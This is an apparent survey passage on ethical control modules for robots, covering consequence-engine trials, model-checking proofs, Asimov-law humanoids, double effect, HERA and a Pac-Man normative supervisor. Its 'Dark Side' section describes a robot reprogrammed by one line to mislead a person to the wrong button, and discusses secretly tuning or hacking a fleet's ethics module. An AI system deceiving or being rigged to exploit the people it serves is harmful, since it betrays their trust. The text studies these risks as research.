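The second half considers only the order of the person's scores, not their size. Suppose one action would leave her with a bump (4) and the robot unharmed, and another would leave her untouched and the robot in the hole. The robot would choose the second action. The second half also ignores the robot's score when two actions are equally good for the person, so it may output one that wrecks the robot with no benefit to her.

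### Three trials with e-pucks

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and had a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, which stood in for the person, avoided obstacles but could not detect the hole.

The simulator needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so the simulation, the engine and the final choice of action all ran on a laptop that communicated with robot A over WiFi. A separate camera system tracked the robots' positions, and robot A used its own infrared sensors only for short-range obstacle avoidance. The hole existed only as coordinates in the software. The researchers had programmed the simulated arena in advance, so robot A could not have responded to a new hazard.

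The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine began a new cycle every half-second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of motion per cycle. That was enough to test about 30 actions, simulating each for 10 seconds. Each action was a destination on a grid of six by five points around the hole and the goal. In 10 seconds robot H covered 70 centimetres, slightly more than the width of the hole.

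A table of scores for 30 changing actions could not be written by hand, so a formula calculated the scores. One term gave higher scores to destinations near robot A's goal. A second, stronger term gave higher scores to destinations near any robot in danger, and it was zero when no robot was in danger.

In the first trial, robot A was alone, and the hole lay on the direct path to its goal. It went round the hole every time. In the second trial, robot H headed straight for the hole. When the simulation predicted that robot H would fall in, robot A left its course to block the way. Robot H's obstacle avoidance then made it turn aside, and robot A went on to its goal. Robot A rescued robot H in every run, but the method depends on robot H swerving. A person who stepped round robot A and carried on would still have fallen in.

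The third trial added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Robot A rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs. It rescued only one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's (2014) blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

### Dithering

Robot A had time to save one robot in each of those 14 runs. The videos show that it started towards one, detected that the other was in danger too, and turned. Winfield calls this dithering, and robot A lost so much time that it reached neither. The engine kept no memory from one cycle to the next, so half a second after robot A set off towards H, the engine compared the two rescues again as though robot A had started neither.

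The same lack of memory helped in the second trial. The simulation assumed that robot H would keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed, which wasn't quite true. Starting afresh every half-second corrected the error as robot A came closer.

Noise helped because real robots never start from exactly the same place at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one robot before the other. Robot A then had a head start on that rescue. Once it had finished, only one robot was left to save, a problem it had already solved in the second trial, and sometimes it had time to reach that robot too. The 58 per cent therefore depends on how evenly the researchers balanced the starting positions, and it isn't an estimate of how often such a robot would save somebody.

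Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they left it out partly because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. The second is a good reason for engineers not to rank one person above another. But a rule that the robot should finish whichever rescue it has begun doesn't rank anyone, and it would probably have saved someone in most of those 14 runs. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already dealt with the problem in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where robots that face two equal harms pick one at random and stick to it.

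The engine has also done well at a task with no moral dilemma. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes a robot crossing a corridor among other moving robots. According to Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots*, the engine cut the share of time that another robot spent inside the crossing robot's safety radius from about 20 per cent to zero on average. The trips became slightly longer, and the robot ran 8 to 10 simulations at each step. Because nobody needed rescuing, this is evidence that the engine's predictions work, but not that its ethical rule does.

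### Checking every possible run

Trials can only sample what a robot does. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that a model checker could examine every possible run. A model checker is a program that takes another program and a logical statement about it, and either confirms that the statement always holds or finds a case in which it fails. This works only if the number of possible situations is finite, which ruled out the physical arena. They wrote the new engine in Java because their checker required it, whereas the original was in Python.

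The new engine returns to the idea of scoring outcomes and then applying a rule, but a filter replaces the two-part rule. The designer lists the types of actor in order of priority, with humans before robots, and assigns a severity to each outcome. Writing harm(h, a) for the total severity of action a for all actors of type h, the filter for one type is:

keep(h, A) = { a in A such that harm(h, a) ≤ harm(h, b) for every b in A }

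The engine applies it first for humans and then, to whatever is left, for the robot:

acceptable actions = keep(robot, keep(human, A))

A second program picks the acceptable action that brings the robot closest to its goal. In the hole example, the human filter leaves only "ahead right", so the robot filter has nothing to remove. If two actions were equally good for the person, the robot filter would discard the one that did the robot more harm, which closes the gap in the 2014 rule.

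The size of the scores matters again when the engine adds up harm over several people. With the numbers from the hole example, three low-speed collisions would total 12 and one fatal fall would score 10, so the engine would let one person die to prevent the three collisions. A designer who noticed this problem could avoid it by scoring a fall at 1,000.

Dennis and colleagues tested the engine on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two simulated humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but the humans sometimes fell into the hole. In several situations the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not reach the human without falling in itself.

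They then proved a weaker statement for each human: if the robot believes that this human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the human does not fall. This is a surprisingly good result, since a robot with a safe path to both humans at once should have to abandon one, but the robot never had safe paths to both when both were in danger. Its first move always took it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and whenever both humans were in danger the hole separated it from the second one. A further calculation showed that the first human never fell and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. Dennis and colleagues attribute this high probability to the corner move and say that a different way of choosing between equally good squares would have changed the outcome.

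A proof on this grid is therefore weak evidence of how a robot would behave on a street. The proof covers 25 squares, one hazard, and people who can only step towards the hole or stay where they are. Pedestrians turn round, run, and step out from behind vans, and a robot on a pavement cannot move to an arbitrary point in one step. The grid didn't even reproduce the e-puck arena, where neither stand-in had a built-in advantage.

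Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine simulates only a single action, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave the robot with only harmful ones later, as the corner move also illustrates. The engine also judges an outcome equally bad in all circumstances, and it cannot treat the robot's destruction as worse than a slight inconvenience to a person.

Their other proof depends less on the grid. They ran the engine alone, with four unnamed actions, and had the model checker try every combination of four outcomes for each action: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. Across all 65,536 cases, the checker proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. It selects one predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative is predicted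 to put the robot or a human in the hole, or to involve a human in a collision. This holds on a street as well as on a grid, but it covers only the engine's predictions, so a robot could satisfy the theorem and still hit a cyclist its engine had failed to detect.

### Humanoids under Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, implemented the idea on the Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons had used. One Nao had the simulating module, which they call an Ethical Layer, and a second Nao stood in for a human. The first robot used the direction of the human's gaze to infer where the human was going. It then simulated up to five destinations for itself, including three points where it might intercept the human. As before, cameras around the arena tracked the robots.

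They used Asimov's three laws as a test code, without endorsing them. After the first law, the second requires a robot to obey humans unless that would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Four experiments, all with the same program, tested the order of priority:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was a dangerous place, and nobody else was at risk | Went to the safe place instead |
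| The human ordered it to the dangerous place | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards danger | Intercepted the human at some risk to itself |
| The human ordered it elsewhere, then walked towards danger | Intercepted the human first, then obeyed |

The second row shows how much the robot's behavior depends on its code of ethics. Anyone who can speak to this robot can order it to its destruction, and it will obey because its designers intended it to.

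Vanderelst and Winfield also required the best action to beat the next best by a margin of 0.2 before the layer would override the robot's current behaviour. They added this margin to stop noise in the scores from causing needless switching, a problem similar to the e-puck's dithering. All four experiments had only one human, so they didn't test the margin on the original dilemma. The margin might keep a robot on a rescue it had begun, but if two rescues were equally urgent, neither might beat the other by enough for the robot to begin either.

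### Proofs about a working robot

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) combined the humanoid experiments with the verification. It criticised the 2015 study as too far removed from the actual robot, because the engine had been rewritten by hand in a different language and the probabilities from the grid were very different from the experimental ones. The new module uses explicit logical rules in Python, which a translator automatically converts into a form the model checker can examine.

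The 2019 design also changed where the actions come from. The e-puck's engine could generate rescues because it considered every point on a grid, which is impractical for a robot with more than a few things to do. The newer module first simulates the tasks that the controller proposes. If all of them leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points on the human's path where the robot could intercept. This partly answers the objection that a filter can only assess what the controller proposes, although the planner can generate only the kind of rescue it was designed for. A recorder, the "ethical black box", stores the options, their scores and the rules applied.

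The module compares tasks by Asimov's laws in order and moves to the next law only when two tasks are about equal on the one before. The model checker proved three properties, one for each law. The third is that the robot chooses a task that puts it in more danger than another only if the other task would be worse for the human or for carrying out the human's order.

With two tasks to compare, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 program states. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the computer after a week without a result. They then added assumptions that ruled out impossible inputs, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. The model still had 1.7 million states, and each proof took about three days. The robot compared five tasks in the rescue experiments, but the proof covers only three. The result probably extends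 to five because the module compares tasks in pairs, but the computer didn't check that case.

Bremner and colleagues argue that in an unpredictable world nobody can prove that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. They describe their machine as the first formally verified ethical robot, but add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. Each of the paper's five experiments is a single demonstration run.

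### A correct program with the wrong rules

A proof that a module follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher (2024) illustrate this in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* with a mistake of their own. They and their co-workers had programmed a simulated smart home with the principle of double effect, which also underlies the governor's damage estimator. Among other things, the principle forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one.

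The home could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The designers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. If a fire broke out at night, people could see to leave only if the lights were on. Using electricity (the bad effect) was therefore a means to escape (the good effect). The principle ruled this out despite the total value of +9, so the home did not evacuate anybody.

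The program had applied the principle correctly, so a proof of the kind in the 2015 and 2019 studies would not have revealed a fault. Asking the future residents to approve the rules would not have been enough either. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have read this short list of values and causes and missed the problem, as the two of them did. The designers could not agree on a remedy at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a by-product of the lights being on rather than a means to the escape.

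They propose checking particular scenarios as well as the general mechanism. For the home, they would check that it always evacuates people if there is a fire, by day or by night. They had done something similar for an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing, with principles that put people first, then animals, the aircraft itself and property. They used a model checker to go through every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on an empty road only if no empty field was available. Checks like these work when people agree on the answer, as they do about fires, but they don't help with real dilemmas and catch only the mistakes that someone thinks to look for.

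*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an alternative from the Andersons' work, an "ethical Turing test" that a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. This tests the content of the rules more directly than a proof does, but it covers only the dilemmas on the test and depends on the choice of ethicist.

Rules can also clash, especially when lawyers, ethicists and users have all contributed to them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to find such faults before a robot goes into use. One checks rules in pairs, including their timing, and the other checks the whole set together. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that lets people from different professions write and debug the rules. If designers cannot find any workable combination of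 rules and abilities, this is a sign, according to the 2026 paper, that they cannot build a compliant robot.

Another approach is to enforce ethical rules while the robot is running. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets out nine rules for a humanoid that helps diabetic patients keep to a diet and exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre. The robot's ordinary software, rather than the ethical rules, handles severe physical problems. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical verification throughout a system's development.

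### One changed line

Even a verified module with good rules is software that someone can edit. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, imagine a person playing a shell game against a swindler with the help of Walter, a robot that can see which cup hides the ball. They built a version with two Nao robots, one playing the human and the other the assistant, and two large buttons on the floor, one correct and one wrong. Only the assistant knew which button was correct. It could walk to either button, point at either one, or do nothing.

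About once a second, the assistant predicted where each of them would end up after each of these five actions. It gave each final position a score between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone half a metre away from it already scores 0.92. The assistant then chose the action with the highest overall value, and one line of the program defined that value:

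| Version | Value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, blocking the human if necessary |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

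Everything else in the program stayed the same. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because a robot needs the same predictions to help a person as to cheat or harm them. The aggressive version also depended on trust. The Nao playing the human always followed the assistant's advice, but a real player would presumably stop listening after losing a few times. A robot that people have learned to rely on could do more damage before they noticed.

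In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield favoured building ethical robots, provided that laws and regulators prevented their misuse. By 2018 they doubted whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. The later version reports the same experiments, with a longer discussion of how a robot's ethics could go wrong outside a laboratory.

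Vanderelst and Winfield consider three ways a robot's ethical module could be misused. A manufacturer might secretly tune the robot to exploit its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests, although the risk to its reputation would deter it somewhat. A user or technician might choose bad settings, by accident or on purpose, which is a reason not to make the ethics adjustable. Most seriously, a hacker might change the rules in a whole fleet of cars at once. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that someone can also hack a car without explicit ethics, but they think such a car is much harder to turn into a weapon. An ethical module concentrates control of the car's behaviour in a few rules, so an attacker has less to change.

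This last argument seems weaker than the experiments. The dangerous part of Walter is the ability to predict what people will do, and a driverless car needs that anyway to avoid hitting them. An attacker who can rewrite the ethical module can probably also rewrite the steering. Keeping the rules in one place also makes them easier for engineers to inspect, and a model checker should expose a reversed sign if someone reruns it on the altered program. The case against adjustable settings is stronger, since a user could accidentally make the same kind of change that Vanderelst and Winfield made in their experiments.

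Both versions of the paper suggest that a robot could confirm its rules with a secure server. If the check fails, the preprint proposes disabling the robot, while the 2018 paper proposes letting it carry on without its ethical module. Switching off is safer for a shell-game assistant, but a car that shuts down in the fast lane of a motorway may kill the people inside it.

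## Combining duties and outcomes when they conflict

The simulated smart home failed to evacuate anyone because its designers had let a duty override a favourable total of outcomes. Most ethical control modules combine duties and outcomes, but designers do so in different ways, so two robots with the same facts and scores can act differently.

### A delivery robot with three bad options

In this example, with invented numbers, a delivery robot is travelling along a shared path when a child runs out in front of it. Three manoeuvres would spare the child. The robot can brake hard, but a cyclist close behind will then ride into it and fall. It can swerve left into a market stall and smash the pottery, or swerve right and brush against a pedestrian, causing a bruise. Sparing the child is worth 50 points in each case. In the table, higher scores are worse.

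| Action | Harm to people | Harm to the robot | Harm to property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Hit the stall | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Brush the pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot also has a deontological rule, "never steer into a person". Six ways of combining the rule and the scores give these results:

| Method | Procedure | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions first | Discard forbidden actions, then take the lowest total harm | Brakes |
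| Prohibition with an override | The same, unless a forbidden action would reduce total harm by more than a threshold T | Brakes if T is 10, brushes the pedestrian if T is 5 |
| Ranked parties | Take the least harm to people, and break ties by harm to the robot, then to property | Hits the stall |
| Ranked principles | Take the action whose gravest breach is the least serious | Hits the stall |
| Weighted sum | Multiply each kind of harm by a weight, add up, and take the lowest score | Brushes the pedestrian if the weights are equal, hits the stall if people count 20 times as much |
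| Double effect | Permit every action that passes four tests | May do any of the three |

The ethical governor first rules out prohibited attacks, then looks for the least damaging of those left. With the same ordering, the delivery robot brakes, even though this hurts the cyclist four times as much as brushing past would have hurt the pedestrian, because the rule forbids steering into people but not stopping in front of them. Braking is also the only action that no set of positive weights could select, because brushing past the pedestrian does at least as well in every column.

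An override lets outcomes defeat the rule when enough is at stake. If H is total harm, the robot may take a forbidden action a only if:

H(best permitted action) − H(a) > T

Here the difference is 7 − 1 = 6. The method is a plain sum when T is 0 and makes the prohibition absolute when T is infinite, so T determines how consequentialist the robot will be. The philosopher W. D. Ross had a similar idea but didn't use a number. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) summarises his view that each duty binds us unless a more important one supersedes it in the particular case.

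The two rankings agree here but work differently. One ranks the parties, as the rewritten consequence engine did with humans and robots, and still measures how much harm each party suffers. ETHAN, the system for unmanned aircraft, ranks principles instead, and Dennis and Fisher explain that it favours plans whose breaches are few and minor. If the principles are ordered as they were for the aircraft's emergency landing, with people first, hitting the stall is the only manoeuvre that doesn't breach the top principle.

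The weighted sum is:

score(a) = w₁ × people + w₂ × robot + w₃ × property

When w₂ and w₃ are both 1, the robot brushes the pedestrian if w₁ is below 14 and hits the stall if w₁ is above 14.

### Double effect and double intention

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may do something that they foresee will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

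1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Diverting it onto a track where it kills one person passes the test, because that death plays no part in saving the five. Pushing someone in front of the trolley to stop it fails the third condition.

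The fourth condition does more work than people sometimes notice. Doctors may not give a potentially lethal dose of painkiller for kidney stones merely because they don't intend the patient to die. For the delivery robot, though, all three manoeuvres pass. The child's safety outweighs the harm in each case, and neither the cyclist's fall, the broken pottery nor the bruise is what saves the child. Double effect sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, and it has nothing to add when several actions pass. (If the designers counted steering into a person as wrong in itself, the first condition would rule out brushing the pedestrian.)

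Walzer thought the doctrine of double effect too easy to satisfy. In his example, a soldier clearing cellars with grenades shouts a warning first, in case a family is hiding in one. If enemy soldiers are there instead, the shout may get him killed. Double effect would let him throw without shouting, since he intends no harm to civilians and their deaths might be proportionate to the military gain. Walzer's double intention, the basis of the governor's damage estimator, also requires the soldier to actively try to reduce the harm to bystanders and to accept some risk to himself in doing so. Walzer doesn't require soldiers to take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation.

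Double intention gives the delivery robot a reason to prefer one of its three permitted actions. If only injuries count, it should hit the stall and accept the damage to itself. This only partly matches Walzer's principle, since most of the damage falls on the stallholder, and Walzer wanted the person creating the danger to bear the harm. In other cases, a robot could accept far more of the harm than a soldier can, because it risks only a repair bill.

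### Trolleys in a theorem prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, put the doctrine into a formal logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A theorem prover then checks whether an action meets the conditions:

permit a only if a is not forbidden AND good(a) − bad(a) > γ AND the robot intends some good effect and no bad one AND no bad effect is a means to a good one

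Here γ is a minimum net benefit. To test whether a harm is a means to the good effect, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether that effect still follows.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their program on two cases in which a trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the robot can switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the robot can push the third person in front of it. Each death scored −1 and γ was 0.5. The program permitted the switch and forbade the push, and only the last condition separated them. If the third person is removed, the switch still saves the two, but in the second case nothing stops the trolley. Most people give the same verdicts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments in which a large number of participants chose in line with the doctrine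 whatever their ethical views. They also cite an experiment in which people judged a robot's choice in such a dilemma differently from a human's, so the match may not carry over to machines.

The calculations for the two cases took about four seconds in total, which is longer than a robot has to react when a child runs out in front of it. The logic also could not handle uncertainty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added a fifth condition, that the robot would prefer not to have to perform the action, but left it out of the program because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

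Applying the doctrine also requires access to a machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One does so only to spare the person, while the other has learned to run down dogs whenever it can. The doctrine permits the first system's action and condemns the second's, so a checker that sees only camera and steering data cannot apply it. The checker could ask the system to report its intentions, but it would then have to trust the report. Some critics doubt that intentions should matter. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that they bear on how well someone deliberated, not on whether the act was permissible. On his view, both systems were right to hit the dog, and engineers should repair the second because it will hit dogs even when no person is in danger.

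### HERA and the man in the boat

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agent), a software library that holds several ethical principles. A programmer writes a causal model of the situation, listing the actions, their consequences, what causes what, how good or bad each consequence is, and what the robot intends by each action. HERA then checks each principle, written as a logical formula, against that model.

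The formula for double effect requires a definition of cause. HERA treats y as a cause of z if both are true and z becomes false when the program forces y to be false. In one test case, a care robot lies to an unmotivated man, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy (+5). If the program removes the false belief, he no longer becomes healthy. The belief is therefore a bad means, and double effect forbids the lie.

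The other two cases were the trolley, with five people on one track and one on the other, and an overloaded boat that will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard. HERA's verdicts on acting were:

| Principle | Divert the trolley | Throw the man overboard | Tell the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (take the highest total) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
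| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The Pareto principle forbids an option only if some other option is better in at least one respect and worse in none. The utilitarian principle forbids inaction in all three cases, but the Pareto principle forbids it only in the boat case, where everyone drowns if the crew does nothing.

It is strange that a doctrine with Catholic roots should let the crew drown a man but not let the robot tell a white lie. The model explains it:

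- boat sinks = NOT (man thrown overboard)
- man dies = man thrown overboard OR boat sinks
- others die = boat sinks

If the crew doesn't throw the man overboard, the boat sinks and he dies anyway, so under HERA's definition of causation, throwing him overboard does not cause his death. His death is also not a means of keeping the boat afloat, because the loss of his weight does that.

Philosophers have long worried about this move, since a person can describe almost any killing so that the death achieves nothing. In HERA, the verdict on pushing a man in front of a trolley would depend on whether the programmer wrote that his body stops the trolley or that his death does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose. The crew is plainly using the man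 in the boat by that test, so Quinn would demand a stronger justification than he would for harm that is only a side effect. But his version doesn't forbid such harm absolutely, so it might still allow the crew to act when the man is certain to drown anyway.

Lindner and colleagues put HERA on IMMANUEL, a robot that discusses dilemmas with people and explains its verdicts, for instance by saying that lying would use a bad means. They list as a limitation that people must build the causal models by hand. This limitation is severe for a robot on a street, because somebody would have to write the model for the child, the cyclist and the stall before the robot encountered them.

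### How each method fails

Absolute prohibitions can leave a robot with no permitted action. Suppose the rule were "never cause a collision with a person", and a bus queue stood where the stall is. All three manoeuvres would break the rule, and so would continuing straight into the child. An armed aircraft can nearly always hold fire, but a robot already moving towards somebody has no neutral action. The principle of double effect can lead to the same deadlock. Lindner and colleagues modelled a deliberately absurd choice between killing three people and baking them a cake. In a version where both results count as bad, double effect forbade both options, while the utilitarian principle permitted the cake as the lesser evil.

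In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) defend a constraint of this kind for healthcare robots. Their principle treats each person as separate, so it forbids killing one to save five. It also distinguishes causing harm from allowing it, which removes many deadlocks because a robot can often avoid causing harm by doing nothing. The distinction is less helpful once a robot has started a task. Hutler and colleagues accept that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge in a patient has caused the resulting infection, not merely allowed it. By the same reasoning, the makers of a delivery robot already heading for the child could hardly say that it only allowed the collision.

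Surgery also requires cutting people, so Hutler and colleagues argue that a surgical robot should class a nicked artery as a harm, but not a proper incision. Double effect needs this sort of exemption even more. In HERA and in the smart home, any consequence with a negative score counts as a bad effect. If a designer scored the incision at −1, the robot would not operate, because the cut is the means to the cure. The same formula could stop a delivery robot with failed brakes from using the stall to halt itself. A defender can fairly reply that the traditional doctrine was about grave harms such as a death, and never covered electricity or pottery. The designer then has to decide which harms are grave, which the four conditions don't specify.

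With weights, the robot always has an option, but enough small losses can outweigh a serious wrong. With people weighted at 20, the robot hits the stall to spare the pedestrian a bruise. If the pottery were worth 25 points instead of 12, it would brush the pedestrian. A higher weight would raise this threshold but not remove it. Even a broken leg, scored at 10 and so counting for 200 after weighting, could be outweighed by damage to a long enough row of stalls. Many consequentialists would accept this, since refusing to trade one loss against another doesn't make either disappear. Some of them regard people's reluctance to push the man in front of the trolley as irrational. Dennis and Fisher raise a more practical objection, arguing that human wellbeing is hard to capture in a single function and that methods which optimise several goals at once make a robot's decisions harder to explain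 and verify.

Rankings have the opposite fault. A robot that puts people strictly before property will wreck the stall to prevent one bruise, however many points the pottery is worth. Ranked principles discard still more information because a plan either breaches a principle or doesn't, so bruising one person and killing ten count equally as breaches of "do not harm people". Designers can split the principle, placing "do not kill" at the top and "do not bruise" below "do not destroy valuable property". That fixes the stall case but still gives no way to compare one death with ten. The advantage of ranked principles is that nobody has to state how many pots a bruise is worth, and a model checker can check every combination of breaches, as it did for the aircraft's emergency landing.

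GenEth, a program by the Andersons, falls between weighting duties and ranking them. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, GenEth compares two actions feature by feature and applies inequalities to the differences. It might accept an action that is clearly worse for privacy because the action is slightly safer for the patient, without using the same trade-off between privacy and safety in every case. Ethicists' judgements on sample cases determine the inequalities, so the method depends on how well those cases cover the situations the robot will face.

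### When moral theories disagree

Each of these methods favors some moral theory. Choosing the weighted sum, for example, favors consequentialism. Lindner and colleagues would rather give a robot several theories and let it use the conflicts between them. If an action passes all of them, more people are likely to accept it. If the theories conflict, the robot can hesitate, show that it is unsure and ask someone. They cite an experiment by Kuhnert and co-workers in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles gave conflicting verdicts in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult, so a conflict may be a useful sign that a case is difficult. The delivery robot cannot wait for an answer, although a care robot deciding whether to lie to Mr. Smith can.

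Developers have since extended HERA with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. According to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), HERA can check separately whether an action uses a person as a means and whether it treats that person as an end.

HERA can also represent doubt about what is good. In the cake example, the robot starts with four possible sets of values, each with a probability of 25 per cent, and updates them when it observes people praising or condemning something. Its belief that an action is permissible is the total probability of the sets of values under which a principle permits it. After one person praises a cake and another condemns a death, the results are:

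| Principle | Belief that baking is permissible | Belief that killing is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.96 | 0.36 |

All three principles now favour the cake. The Pareto figure for killing stays high because neither option is better in every respect, so that principle permits killing even when both results are bad. Lindner and colleagues keep a separate figure for each principle, so a robot would still need a way to choose between them in order to act.

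Arkin and colleagues propose to choose by emotion. Their robot would work out what Kantian, utilitarian and Rossian ethics each recommend, and a simulated moral emotion would select which recommendation to follow. For empathy, the strength of the emotion in robot i in situation j is:

empathy(i, j) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

Here βⱼ is the situation's power to evoke empathy, θᵢ is the robot's threshold, and aⱼ is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the situation calls for an empathic response. One planned test was a robot playing a game with a child. Letting the child win is a small deception, which a strict Kantian would reject and a utilitarian might welcome if the child is getting upset. Arkin and colleagues planned to compare the robot's choices with those of ordinary people and of ethics experts. The 2019 paper describes the design but includes no results from these comparisons. The approach suits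 games better than collisions. The robot would also play honestly with calm children but let frustrated ones win, so children would probably soon learn to act frustrated.

Hutler and colleagues regard the remaining trade-offs as political questions. They recommend researching what the people affected need and value, then making the decisions through democratic institutions, much as governments settle trade-offs in public health. On this view, an engineer at the delivery company should not decide whether people count for more or less than 14 times as much as pottery.

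## Adding moral rules to robots run by learned models

The delivery robot chose among three manoeuvres that its designers had scored. A robot controlled by a trained neural network may have no such list of scored actions. The network uses millions of numerical weights to turn camera images or a spoken instruction into an action, so an engineer has no written rule to edit. Retraining takes time and may change behaviour that was fine before. If the network also takes orders in ordinary language, people can ask for things that nobody thought to write a rule about.

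Designers have mostly left the learned network unchanged and added a module that limits its options or checks its tasks. Some modules remove forbidden actions before the network chooses. Others use a second network to estimate the risk of a task, or give a language model a written list of rules. Most tests so far have used games, text or pictures rather than robots at work.

### Removing forbidden moves

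In one common kind of reinforcement learning, the program learns a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. The program normally takes the action with the highest number. A module can narrow the choice without touching what the program has learned:

chosen action = the a in permitted(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

A shield is one such module. Its designers state a safety condition in temporal logic, which can express ideas such as "never" and "until", and a program works out in advance how to keep the learner away from unsafe situations. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, instead built a normative supervisor that works out which actions comply at each step as the learner runs, so people can change the rules at any time.

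The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule about what is obligatory or forbidden holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. This logic can handle duties that begin only after a rule is broken. In a standard example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Temporal logic has no good way to express the second duty.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character eats food pellets in a maze and tries to avoid two ghosts. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The main rule was that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. "Eat" is not one of the game's moves, which are north, south, east, west and stop, so the supervisor also needed rules about what counts as eating. Each turn went like this:

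1. The game sent the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, which ghosts were scared, and the available moves.
2. The supervisor turned these into logical facts and added the relevant definitions, such as "moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north".
3. A theorem prover derived which moves the rule forbade, and the supervisor removed them.
4. The learned policy picked the best move that was left.

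The ghosts moved at random, so the supervisor removed any move that might end in eating one. If no moves were left, it scored each move by the number of rules that applied minus the number that had to be overridden, and let the policy choose among the highest-scoring moves.

Over 1,000 games with each version, the results were:

| Version | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
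| Without the supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| With the supervisor | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |

Pac-Man scored less because it no longer earned points for ghosts, but it won just as often. The theorem prover took about a millisecond per turn. The supervisor logged every breach, and nearly all happened when scared ghosts closed in from both sides of a passage, leaving no permitted move.

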